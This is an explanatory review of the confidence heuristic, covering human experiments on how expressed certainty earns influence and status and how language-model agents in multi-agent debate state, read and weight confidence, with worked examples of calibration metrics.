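# The confidence heuristic: how expressed certainty earns influence among people and among language-model agents

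## Confidence, calibration, status and how language-model agents deliberate

The confidence heuristic is the habit of judging how believable a statement is by how confidently someone expresses it. Psychologists have looked for it in people judging witnesses, financial advisers and job candidates, and in pairs who have to agree on an answer. The question now extends to language-model agents, meaning running copies of a large language model, each with its own instructions and messages. Developers set several agents to work on one problem, let them read one another's answers, and take whatever the group settles on.

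Suppose two students have to agree on whether the sentence "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida" is true. One is nearly sure that it is, and the other doubts it but cannot say much to support the doubt. The hesitant student is right, because Lima is about three degrees of longitude east of Miami. Most people get this wrong because they picture South America directly below North America. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had 40 pairs of students judge true-or-false statements about geography, first alone and then together. When partners had disagreed, the more confident one's answer became the joint answer about 65% of the time, excluding ties. Accuracy on ordinary statements rose from 79% alone to 89% together. On misleading ones like the Lima sentence, it fell from 34% to 21%, and the students were more confident in their wrong joint answers than they had been in their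 individual ones. Confidence was not the only cause. Across this experiment and a companion one with line drawings, always choosing the more confident partner's answer would have lowered accuracy on misleading items less than the real conversations did, so the students' arguments probably also led them toward wrong answers.

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) partly explains when following the more confident member is a mistake. Confidence follows how popular an answer is, not whether it is correct. The surer of two people is therefore probably right if they disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong if they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, since Sydney is the popular answer. Following the confident member usually works because the popular answer to most questions is correct, but a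 listener who has only the other person's manner to go on cannot tell which questions are exceptions.

### Confidence, overconfidence and status

Private confidence is the certainty that a person holds. Stated confidence is the certainty that a person or agent expresses, in words or as a number, and it is all that a listener gets. People have reasons to state more or less confidence than they hold. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), which reviews how people and language models express doubt, lists several of them. Speakers hedge to be polite to a boss or a teacher, or because an error would hurt them, and they overstate their confidence to persuade.

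Overconfidence is a belief in one's own ability or correctness that is higher than the facts warrant. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using the word for three different things. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student who got three of ten quiz questions right thinks she got five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain figures such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges contain the right figure.

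Overestimation (thinking you did better than you did) and overplacement (wrongly thinking you did better than others) often move in opposite directions. Suppose everyone expects to score five on a quiz, but the quiz is very hard and everyone scores two. One student senses that it went badly and lowers her estimate of her own score to three. She knows less about how the others did, so she lowers her estimate of their scores only to four. She has overestimated her score and placed herself below people who did no better. On an easy quiz, the same reasoning makes people underestimate their own scores and still think they beat the others. Moore and Healy base their theory on this difference between what people know about themselves and what they know about others. Evidence about one form of overconfidence therefore does not carry over to another.

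They also point out that the most popular research design cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. In that design, people answer a question and state the probability that they got it right, and a figure that is too high counts as both. Asking a language model for a percentage beside each answer uses the same design, so it has the same limit. It also cannot measure overplacement, which requires a comparison with others.

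Status is the respect, prominence and influence that a group grants one of its members. Influence is narrower and means the difference a member makes to what the others answer or what the group decides. Deference is moving one's answer towards another's because of who they are or how they speak. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava has heard from her sister that the Thai place is better, and Ben knows nothing about either place. Ben would do well to defer to Ava because she sounds sure, even if she never says why. If Ava had repeated her sister's report and Ben had found it convincing, she would have had just as much influence, but through evidence. The two cases look alike to an observer, and it takes an experiment designed for the purpose to tell them apart.

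### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a group benefits from following its confident member depends on how stated confidence relates to accuracy, in two distinct ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If confidence is well calibrated, answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual measures.

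Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting answers into bins according to their stated confidence. In each bin *b* one takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all *n* answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − average confidence_b |

Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

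Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (c − y)²

A lower score is better, and the score mixes calibration with discrimination. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

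Three hypothetical agents each get half their answers right. Agent A always states 95% confidence, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 45 points. Agent B states 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Its gap is 5 points on the right answers and 85 on the wrong ones, which also averages 45. For comparison, Agent C always states 50%, so its gap is zero.

| Agent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
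|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 95% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| B: 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1 |
| C: always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A and B are equally badly calibrated. Yet somebody who knows B's habits can accept everything it says at 95%, throw out everything at 85%, and never be wrong, while A's confidence gives no help at all. C is perfectly calibrated and just as useless as A for picking out right answers, though it has the best Brier score of the three. (ECE is also touchy about its bins. Put 80% to 100% into a single bin and B's error drops to 0.40, with no change in anything B said.)

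In a group, B's confidence helps a listener compare B's answers with one another, but it does not by itself help anyone compare them with A's. Suppose B were more modest and said 80% when right and 60% when wrong. Its discrimination would still be perfect, but a group that always took the most confident answer would side with A in every disagreement, even when B was right. People also differ in how high they usually rate their confidence. In his 2012 study, Koriat corrected for this by rescaling everyone's ratings to a common average and spread before comparing them. A real group can do that only if it has seen enough of each member's ratings.

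### How a debate among agents runs

Multi-agent debate is the standard setting in which agents read each other's answers. Several agents answer a question, then read the other answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out an early version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly with three agents and two rounds.

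1. Each agent receives the same question and answers it alone, with its reasoning. Copies of one model still give different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. The program that runs the debate pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated response.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may repeat its old one. A change of answer after reading peers is a flip.
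4. The program repeats the reading and revising for a set number of rounds.
5. It counts the answers from the last round and returns the most common one.

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent sets up the wrong equation, turns to trial and error, and gets 225 gems. The other correctly calculates 595. After reading this, the first agent recalculates, makes a different mistake, and gets 560. In the next round it agrees with 595 without showing any calculation, so the transcript does not show whether it recognized its mistake or deferred. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were rather agreeable, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

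With the 2023 version of ChatGPT, the procedure raised accuracy on arithmetic to 82%, against 69% for a plain majority vote without discussion. Later results are less favorable. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten identical small models and found that debate was no more accurate than letting each agent revise its own answer in isolation, and required processing two to three times as much text. Agreement at the end of a debate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because agents that have read each other's answers are no longer independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) notes the temptation to treat such agreement as corroboration.

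The basic procedure doesn't require agents to state their confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, give a reason for agents to do so, based on an earlier theoretical result. If identical agents count every peer's answer equally, the expected chance of a right answer stays the same from one round to the next. To do better, agents need a basis for giving some answers more weight than others, and confidence is an obvious candidate. In their version, each agent gives its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the others read both. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents see each peer's answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a shortened version of the reasoning.

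The system running the agents can also use their stated confidence. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes some systems in which a separate program uses it to weight the agents' claims, and others that check it beforehand to decide whether a debate is worth holding. In a confidence-weighted vote, each answer counts in proportion to the confidence stated for it. Confidence routing goes further and lets the agent that reports the highest confidence speak next or decide. Either rule would favor agent A above, which states 95% confidence in every answer.

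### Three ways to read an agent's confidence

An agent conveys confidence through its wording, such as "it might be Lima" or "it is certainly Lima", because it has no face or tone of voice. But wording is imprecise. According to the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand the word "possible" to mean anything between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%.

A prompt can instead ask the model to give its confidence as a number. Numbers are easy to compare and score, and anyone who can send the model a message can collect them. But the model generates "95" the same way it generates the rest of its sentence, so numbers that are common in its training data may show up in its reports. Ulmer and colleagues found that 100 appears very often in newspaper articles, where people like to say they are 100% certain.

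The remaining source is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and anyone who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to produce its answer. A variant is to show the model the question and its own proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the word "True". Many deployed systems do not expose these probabilities.

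The three readings can disagree, partly because they measure different things. A token probability belongs to a string of text, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of a single answer, and a model can be sure of the fact but unsure how to phrase it. Training can also make the readings disagree, because companies tune their models on human ratings of answers. Ulmer and colleagues cite one study in which this tuning made token probabilities worse calibrated and reported numbers better calibrated. They cite another in which the scoring models used for the tuning gave hedged statements lower scores, which pushes wording towards certainty. The effect on reported numbers is not settled, since Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the tuning makes those more overconfident as well.

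The audience also affects how models express confidence. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. The mix of words and numbers the models used to express confidence changed with the roles, and so did the calibration of both.

In a debate, the other agents see only an agent's wording and the number it reports, while the token probability is available only to whoever runs the model. The token probability is therefore the closest thing an agent has to private confidence, though it matches only loosely, as the Paris example shows. Lin and colleagues note that even well-calibrated numbers, which are right on average over many answers, can misrepresent the model's internal state on any particular one.

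### Three views of the human evidence

One view is that following confident people is sensible because the confidence people express mostly matches what they know. On this view, when partners share interests, the more confident one is usually the better guide, and a game-theoretic model supports this claim. A second view is that overconfidence earns status because people who overrate themselves relative to others behave as able people do, and groups reward that behaviour whether or not the ability is there. A third is that listeners correct for confidence that proves wrong. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, for example, reports two experiments with students which showed that an error can reduce a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's.

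These views differ on three factual questions. The first is whether stated confidence tracks what the speaker knows. The second is whether listeners see a source's track record, meaning how often it has been right before, and use it when they do. The third is whether a confident speaker loses influence after an error. For language-model agents, we must first ask whether they yield to a peer's confidence at all, or only to majorities and arguments. The practical question is whether the group's answer ends up better or worse when they do yield to confidence.

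## The view that following confident people is sensible

Following the more confident person is a good rule if people's confidence comes from what they know and nobody gains by faking it. Thomas and McFadyen named the confidence heuristic in 1995, in a paper that used game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide) to show when the rule works. They ran no experiments. In 2018, Pulford and colleagues published the first test of the complete idea, that knowledge makes people more confident and confidence makes them more influential.

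### The game-theoretic model

The model applies to choices like Ava and Ben's between two restaurants. Both would most like to eat together at the better restaurant, but they would rather eat together at the worse one than fail to agree. One of them knows more about the options, but neither can directly show the other how good their information is. Game theorists call this a common-interest game with asymmetric information.

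Thomas and McFadyen added the assumptions that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their knowledge and that listeners find a claim persuasive in proportion to the confidence the speaker expresses. They proved that, under these assumptions, the pair reliably reaches the option that is best for both.

Suppose Ava and Ben each receive 40p if they both choose the better option, 20p if they both choose the worse one, and nothing if they choose differently. (Pulford's pairs later played for these amounts.) Ava's information points to the better option 90% of the time. Ben is guessing, so he is right half the time.

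1. If each of them follows their own information, they both choose the better option 45% of the time and both choose the worse one 5% of the time. Otherwise they disagree and get nothing. Each earns 0.45 × 40 + 0.05 × 20 = 19p on average.
2. If they always follow Ben, each earns 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30p.
3. If they always follow Ava, each earns 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38p.

Ben can't inspect Ava's information, but he can compare her near certainty with his own doubt and follow her, which raises their earnings from 19p to 38p. He has no reason to bluff, because if he claimed to be certain, Ava might follow him and his own earnings would fall to 30p. Of the 19p gain, 11p comes from agreement alone, since they would gain that much even by following Ben's guesses. The other 8p comes from following Ava instead of Ben.

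More generally, let *p* be the chance that Ava is right and *q* the chance that Ben is. If they disagree about two options, exactly one of them is right. Provided that their errors are unrelated, the chance that it is Ava is:

P(Ava is right, given that they disagree) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If Ava is right 90% of the time and Ben 60%, this comes to 86%. It is above one half whenever *p* is greater than *q*, even if their errors are related. A listener therefore needs to know only whose confidence is higher. Ava and Ben could both overstate their confidence by ten points and still follow the right person. They go wrong if one of them exaggerates much more than the other, or if confidence comes from something other than knowledge, as it did with Koriat's misleading questions, where people felt sure of answers that were popular but wrong.

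### Three experiments with unequal evidence

To test the model, Pulford and colleagues needed pairs in which one person knew more, without either knowing who it was. They showed 28 pairs of students the same nine photographs of faces. Each student also had a likeness of a suspect, made with software that British police use, and could describe it to the other but not show it. One likeness closely resembled one of the nine faces, and the other resembled none. The pair talked for up to two minutes, and then each student wrote down an answer. Each student had the closer likeness in some trials but not in others.

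In a pilot study, people who worked alone chose the right face 73% of the time with the strong likeness and 7% of the time with the weak one. Students with the weak likeness chose it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Students with the strong likeness chose it 66% of the time after talking to their partners, somewhat less than the people in the pilot, so their partners probably talked some of them out of the right answer.

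The second experiment used simpler material. Each of 41 pairs saw two shapes and had to decide which was closer in size to a third. Without knowing it, the partners had slightly different third shapes. One partner's shape was close in size to one of the two options, and the other's was halfway between them. A third experiment, with 39 pairs, used the same task to compare conversation with text messages.

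| Experiment | Agreed on the answer that the strong evidence favored | Agreed on another answer | Disagreed | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 61% | 32% | 7% | 0.51 |
| Shapes | 86% | 8% | 6% | 0.94 |
| Shapes, by talk or text | 85% | 10% | 6% | 0.88 |

Partial η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in persuasion explained by the strength of the evidence, after excluding the variation explained by other factors. In the second experiment, the gap between strong and weak evidence was almost four standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 3.95), in a field where 0.8 counts as large. Assertiveness, enjoyment of hard thinking and the other traits measured in the first two experiments made no detectable difference.

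The 32% figure for faces overstates how often the less informed partner prevailed. Pulford and colleagues counted every agreement on a wrong face as a win for the partner with weak evidence, but people with strong evidence also picked wrong faces on their own, 27% of the time in the pilot.

Students were more confident when they had strong evidence, as the first assumption requires. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 70 with strong evidence and 57 with weaker evidence in the experiment with faces, 84 and 68 in the one with shapes, and 82 and 71 in the third (partial η² of 0.49, 0.56 and 0.32). They gave these ratings after the discussion, when a persuaded partner had probably become more confident, so the original differences may have been larger.

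The pilot for the shapes task gives clearer results because people did it alone. With strong evidence, they were right about 90% of the time and 86% confident on average. With weak evidence, they were practically guessing, at 53% accuracy, but were badly overconfident at 74%. Strong evidence raised accuracy by more than 37 points but confidence by only 12. Confidence was therefore poorly calibrated, but it still discriminated well enough for a listener to tell whom to follow, because people with strong evidence were more confident.

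### Confidence in text messages

In the third experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others sat in separate rooms and typed messages. Pulford and colleagues expected the typing pairs to do worse because they couldn't hear a firm tone of voice or see a doubtful face. They found no significant difference in confidence or persuasion. A sample this small could have missed a modest difference, but the effect of strong evidence was still clear when pairs typed. This matters for language-model agents because they have only text to go on.

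The typing pairs seldom discussed how sure they were; the better-informed partner usually just proposed an answer first. Across both kinds of conversation, students made the first suggestion on 73% of trials when they had strong evidence and 27% when they had weak evidence (partial η² = 0.61). Those who suggested an answer first more often also persuaded their partners more often, with correlations of 0.40 when their evidence was strong and 0.43 when it was weak. Speaking first without giving an answer had no such link with persuasion, and often signaled doubt, as when someone opened by asking what the other person thought the answer was.

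The correlation with weak evidence is a reason for caution, because it suggests that a quick answer can persuade people even when little evidence supports it. Students who scored high on dominance and low on openness also persuaded their partners more often when their evidence was weak, but neither trait made a detectable difference when the evidence was strong.

A standard multi-agent debate removes this cue, because all the agents give their first answers before the discussion starts. Agents have to judge each other's confidence from wording and reported numbers instead of from timing, as the students did. Some systems let agents speak in turn, but if a program sets the order in advance, speaking first doesn't indicate anything about what an agent knows.

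### Did confidence itself persuade?

Pulford and colleagues varied the strength of people's evidence, which in turn affected their confidence. Strong evidence could therefore have persuaded partners by some route other than confidence, for instance by giving its holder better things to say. This is plausible for the task with faces, since the students compared ears, eyebrows and an earring. It is less plausible for the task with shapes, where one typical conversation consisted of "A?", "A" and "Yeah".

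A student with weak evidence might also have accepted almost any suggestion. *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (Wesson, 2005) reports nine linked experiments on everyday expressions of certainty and doubt, and finds that people relied more on a speaker's confidence when their own was lower. This is sensible if they judge their own ignorance correctly. Somebody guessing between two options gains 40 percentage points of accuracy by deferring to a person who is right 90% of the time, while somebody who is right 80% of the time gains only 10. The face experiment may show the same pattern. When the likely gap between the partners' initial confidence was below about 25 points, the better-informed partner tended to be noticeably less persuasive.

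Price and Stone (2004) varied confidence directly. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, they asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and confidence affected how knowledgeable they thought the advisers were. So confidence influences listeners on its own, but here it led them to the adviser whose probabilities were less accurate. This is a problem for anyone who defends the heuristic on the grounds that confidence reflects knowledge.

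### When both partners know something

In Pulford's experiments, one partner had nearly all the useful evidence, so a pair could hardly do better than its better-informed member. Bahrami and colleagues (2010), whose work Pulford and colleagues describe, studied pairs in which both partners had evidence of their own. The partners judged faint visual patterns and had to agree on a joint answer. Their joint decisions improved only if they could talk to each other, but did so even when nobody told them whether they had been right. Bahrami and colleagues concluded that people can convey their own confidence and understand other people's well enough to use it optimally.

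A pair like this can be more accurate than either member alone, because the two do well at different times. Suppose two people each get a clear look half the time and a poor look the other half. Each is right 90% of the time after a clear look and 60% after a poor one, which averages 75% when deciding alone. Together, they follow whoever is surer on each occasion and toss a coin when they are equally sure. If their clear looks are independent, at least one of them has a clear look 75% of the time, so their joint accuracy rises to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%.

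The benefit depends on both people using the same scale to express confidence. If one sounds surer than the other even after a poor look, the pair always follows that person and its accuracy falls back to 75%. Pulford and colleagues note that people in groups deal with this by intuitively matching their statements of confidence to a common scale. This matching restores the pair's accuracy to 82.5%, because either person then sounds sure only after a clear look.

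Matching confidence can reduce accuracy when one partner is better than the other. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time after a clear look and 75% after a poor one, while a novice is right 65% and 55% of the time. If both state these figures honestly, the expert is always more confident, so the pair always follows the expert and is right 85% of the time. If they match, each sounds sure after a clear look and unsure after a poor one. The pair then follows the novice when only the novice had a clear look, and chooses at random between them when they sound equally sure. Their accuracy falls to 76%, compared with 85% for the expert alone.

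Listeners can make a similar mistake even when nobody adjusts their confidence. The equality bias is a tendency to give partners' opinions similar weight even when one partner is clearly more competent. If the expert and the novice settled every disagreement with a coin toss, their accuracy would fall to 72.5%. Pulford's pairs avoided this in the shapes task, where the less informed partner rarely prevailed. But the strong evidence kept switching between partners, so neither had to accept always being the weaker one. It might be harder to defer to the same person every time.

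### When interests diverge

The model doesn't cover cases where the better-informed person gains by misleading the other, as when a used-car dealer confidently promises that a car has years left in it. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, set up this kind of conflict with 55 pairs and the shapes task. Each player's payoff was £30 if both were right and £20 if both were wrong. If only one was right, that player's payoff was £60 and the other's was £0 or £10. Only two participants, chosen by lottery, received a payment. A better-informed player could therefore double the prize by letting the other get it wrong.

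Most players gave the right answer anyway. The table gives the main patterns of behavior among the better-informed players.

| What the better-informed player did | Share of trials | Average payoff to that player | Partner chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested the right answer first and kept to it | about 63% | 36.0 | 80% |
| Let the partner suggest first, then gave the right answer | 26% | 36.7 | 78% |
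| Suggested the wrong answer first and kept to it | about 4% | 54.2 | 19% |
| Let the partner suggest first, then gave the wrong answer | 3% | 52.1 | 26% |

Pulford and colleagues interpret holding back as deceptive confidence signaling, because a player who waits seems less sure. They conclude that better-informed players attempted some deception on roughly a third of trials. That figure is probably too high, because much of the waiting may have been innocent. Players who waited and then gave the right answer earned hardly more than those who gave it at once, and their partners were right almost as often. The better-informed player let the other suggest an answer first on 31% of trials, compared with 27% in the 2018 experiment, where nobody could gain by deceit. Players seldom lied, although lying was far more profitable than waiting.

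The players with weak evidence chose the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who worked alone in the earlier pilot, so they still learned something from partners who had a reason to mislead them. But the stakes were low and the players sat face to face, so the result may not hold where deception is more profitable or easier.

The 2025 payments also help with a weakness of the 2018 design, in which disagreement paid nothing. A student who expected her partner to write down A did best to write down A as well, even if she was sure it was wrong, because agreeing on a wrong answer still paid 20p. So her answer didn't show that she believed her partner. Under the later payments, somebody who expects her partner to write down the answer he suggested should agree only if she thinks it more than 57% likely to be right (67% when the lowest payoff is 10). After an honest first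 suggestion, 80% of partners chose the right answer. If 53% would have chosen it alone, then more than half of those who would have been wrong followed their partner, and under these payments wanting to agree was not enough reason to do so.

The other 20% rejected an honest answer and usually ended up with the lowest payoff. Over the whole experiment, players with weak evidence lost far more often by rejecting the truth than by believing a lie. Pulford and colleagues suggest that these players mistrusted their partners, but on average the players thought it unlikely that their partners had deceived them, and some may just have relied on their own judgment.

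### When people can give reasons

Pulford and colleagues chose tasks on which people find it hard to explain their answers, because they expected confidence to matter most there. They cite Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) for the finding that when an answer can be demonstrated, someone who knows it can sometimes convince others by argument without sounding very confident. Trouche and colleagues concluded that arguments are a better explanation than confidence for the success of groups that reason together.

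Confidence can still matter on questions with a right answer. Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) compared five possible influences on whether people took advice on such a task, and only the adviser's confidence predicted it. The two findings are compatible because an argument can persuade only if the speaker gives it and the listener can follow it. When either condition fails, the listener has little besides confidence to judge by.

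Pulford and colleagues think reasons also explain why the heuristic worked less well with faces than with shapes. Students could talk at length about hairstyles and mouths, which left less room for signals of confidence. Pairs agreed on the right face 12 percentage points less often than people with strong evidence had picked it alone. For shapes, the gap was 5 points. But the face task was also harder and offered nine options instead of two, so the comparison can't show that the extra discussion caused the larger gap.

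Language-model agents in a debate usually read one another's reasoning as well as the answers. Many of the problems researchers give them, including Du and colleagues' arithmetic problems, have solutions that a reader can check line by line. An agent that can check them has little need to rely on a peer's confidence.

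## The view that overconfidence earns status

Students in Pulford's experiments grew more confident when they had better evidence, so their confidence was a usable guide to who knew more. Groups often have the harder task of judging which members are generally able. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, argue that people can gain status by overrating themselves. A group wants its most able members to have the most influence, but it can't see ability directly, so it judges by behavior. People who believe they are better than others act as the group expects able people to act, so the group takes them to be competent and gives them respect and influence, whether or not the belief is true.

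Anderson and colleagues also wanted to explain why so many people think they are better than others. Psychologists had mostly attributed this to a desire to maintain self-esteem, aided by biases in attention and memory. The status-enhancement account adds a social benefit, claiming that overconfidence raises status and that wanting status makes people overconfident. Four of the six studies in the 2012 paper concern the first claim and two concern the second.

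### Separating overconfidence from ability

Able people have good reason to rate themselves highly, and groups have good reason to give them status, so researchers have to control for ability to measure the effect of overconfidence. Subtracting people's actual percentile rank from the rank they claim is not enough. Someone who outperformed 95% of the others can overrate their rank by at most five points, while someone who outperformed only 10% can overrate it by up to 90. The people with the largest differences would mostly be poor performers, who might have low status for that reason alone.

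The residual method avoids this. A regression finds the straight line that best predicts people's estimates of their own rank from their actual rank. Overconfidence is how far above that line a person's estimate lies:

overconfidence = estimated percentile − (*a* + *b* × actual percentile)

The regression estimates *a* and *b*, and the resulting scores are uncorrelated with measured ability. Suppose *a* is 40 and *b* is 0.4 for three hypothetical students.

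| Student | Actual percentile | Own estimate | Usual estimate at that rank | Residual | Simple difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20 | 48 | 48 | 0 | +28 |
| Eli | 50 | 75 | 60 | +15 | +25 |
| Farah | 90 | 90 | 76 | +14 | 0 |

Dana overrates herself by 28 points, but the method counts her as average because most people with scores as low as hers do the same. Most top scorers underrate themselves, so Farah, who rates herself accurately, comes out almost as overconfident as Eli. A high residual means that someone is more confident than other people with the same score. A group that gives such people more status may be rewarding a false belief, like Eli's, or an accurate one, like Farah's.

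Another problem is that tests measure ability imperfectly. Suppose half of the variation in scores on a short test is luck, and people's ratings of their own ability contain just as much error, unrelated to the luck. The residual, meaning the part of self-ratings that test scores don't predict, then still has a correlation of about 0.41 with true ability, because people know things about themselves that the test missed. A defender of the confidence heuristic could say that groups are responding to this knowledge. Testing that explanation requires an experiment that changes people's confidence without changing their ability.

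### Status in short-term and longer-term groups

In Studies 1 to 3, Anderson and colleagues used naturalistic and experimental designs to test whether overconfidence raises status. They found that it did, in both short-term and longer-term groups. The longer-term groups matter because status among people who have just met might not last.

But time together corrects people's false impressions only if they learn one another's real abilities. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) acknowledge in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* that people in the 2012 studies were unlikely to do so.

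Experiments are stronger evidence here than naturalistic studies because they can rule out the influence of ability that a test misses. But they are hard to do well. Mayoral, Ronay and Oostrom (2024), in *Overconfidence and the Pursuit of High-Status Positions*, point out that overconfidence is a fairly stable trait. Researchers can give people false feedback about their competence, but Mayoral and colleagues doubt that this deeply changes how people see themselves.

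The results of any experiment with feedback also depend on its comparison group. If people in that group learn that they did worse than they thought, they may become discouraged, contribute less, and so earn less respect. The groups could then differ in status even if overconfidence had not raised anyone's status.

Nobody appears to have repeated Studies 1 to 3, which directly tested whether overconfidence earns status. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public database of replication studies, lists one replication of the 2012 paper, and it covers Study 5.

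### Behavior that observers take for competence

If overconfidence brings status, something in the behavior of overconfident people must impress others. To identify it, Study 4 used a method that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared judgment to looking through a lens. Observers have to infer competence from outward signs, such as a firm voice. The researcher records these signs and measures how closely each one is related to the trait in question and how heavily observers rely on it. When observers rely heavily on a sign that is only weakly related to the trait, their judgments are wrong in a predictable direction.

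*The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals* (Belmi, Neale and colleagues, 2019) summarizes findings by Anderson and colleagues on why overconfident people seem competent. Overconfident people were particularly likely to speak up, used a confident and factual tone of voice, and seemed calm and relaxed. Observers took these behaviors as signs of competence. Competent people did not show the same signs, and observers failed to recognize their competence. Anderson and colleagues suggested that where competence is hard to judge, observers may not be able to tell competent people from people who only seem competent.

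This seems to conflict with Pulford's results, since her better-informed students were more confident and quicker to suggest an answer. But Pulford and colleagues varied each student's evidence from trial to trial, and anyone can tell a close likeness from a vague one. Anderson and colleagues compared different people, and someone who has seen only her own attempts at a task has little basis for judging whether she is better at it than a stranger. So a person's confidence may be a good guide to which of her answers to trust, but a poor way to choose between people.

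Belmi and colleagues studied the same chain of events in job interviews. Students took a trivia test and, a week later, did a mock hiring interview that was recorded on video. More than 900 people recruited online each watched one video and rated the applicant's competence. Students from higher social classes were more overconfident, though on average they had done no better on the test. The judges saw the more overconfident students as more competent and more worth hiring.

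The judges were strangers who saw one short performance, and the account predicts that manner will outweigh ability in that situation. But the judges may not have been wrong, because they were assessing job applicants, and an interview draws on abilities that a trivia test doesn't measure. Students from well-off families might have had more practice at talking to employers, or might have sounded like the people who usually get good jobs. Belmi and colleagues measured the students' overconfidence but didn't manipulate it, so advantages like these could explain some of its apparent effect.

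The researchers chose to study overplacement rather than other forms of overconfidence, partly because people who rank themselves too high tend to show it in their manner, for instance by speaking first and with authority. Unlike a relaxed posture, an explicit claim such as "I am 100% sure" can be shown to be false, and the speaker then has to answer for it. Such claims therefore do somewhat less for a person's reputation in the long run.

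### Does wanting status make people overconfident?

The second claim in the status-enhancement account is that the desire for status motivates overconfidence. In Study 5, Anderson and colleagues found that people with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident about how well they had done on a task relative to others. In Study 6, they manipulated the desire for status and concluded that it promotes overconfidence.

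Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence*, repeated Study 5 as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted the study's plan before anyone knew the results. They again found that people with a stronger desire for status tended to be more overconfident, though the relationship was modest. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, it was 0.19 with the original questionnaire on desire for status (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.28) and 0.31 with a different one (0.22 to 0.39).

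This replication measured people's desire for status and how they rated themselves, but not whether overconfidence earned them status in a group. Someone could want status, overrate herself as a result, and still not gain any. The 2026 result therefore does not directly support the claim in the title of the 2012 paper, although Mayiwar and colleagues describe it as support for the status-enhancement hypothesis.

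Mayiwar and colleagues also ran a follow-up experiment to test whether the desire for status causes overconfidence, placing participants in either a competitive or a cooperative group setting. The competitive setting made people want status more (0.34), and those who wanted it more were more overconfident (0.38). The setting had no direct effect on overconfidence, but they report an indirect association through the desire for status. Multiplying the two links gives about 0.13, which would be a small effect. The second link is also only a correlation, because participants were randomly assigned to a setting but not to a level of desire for status. People who think highly of themselves may want status because they think they deserve it. The follow-up therefore does not clearly support the causal claim, and Study 6 remains the more direct experimental evidence for it.

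Social class may be one reason why people differ in this motive. Belmi and colleagues argue that middle-class families, schools and workplaces encourage people to stand out and voice their opinions, while working-class settings put more weight on fitting in and on confidence that matches what one knows. Across four studies with 152,661 people in all, including a large study of small-business owners in Mexico, people of higher social class were more overconfident. In a later study, this was true even though they did no better than others on the task. A stronger desire for high social rank partly accounted for the difference. If interviewers mistake this overconfidence for competence, it gives people of higher social class a further advantage.

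*Be careful what you wish for* reports that people give less status to those who seem to want it. In one experiment, participants read about somebody with habits such as a strong work ethic. Some were told that the person wanted status, and others that the person wanted achievement. A penalty for seeming to want status would help explain why sincere overconfidence might work better than a bluff, since a person who truly thinks she has the best answer can push it without seeming to want status.

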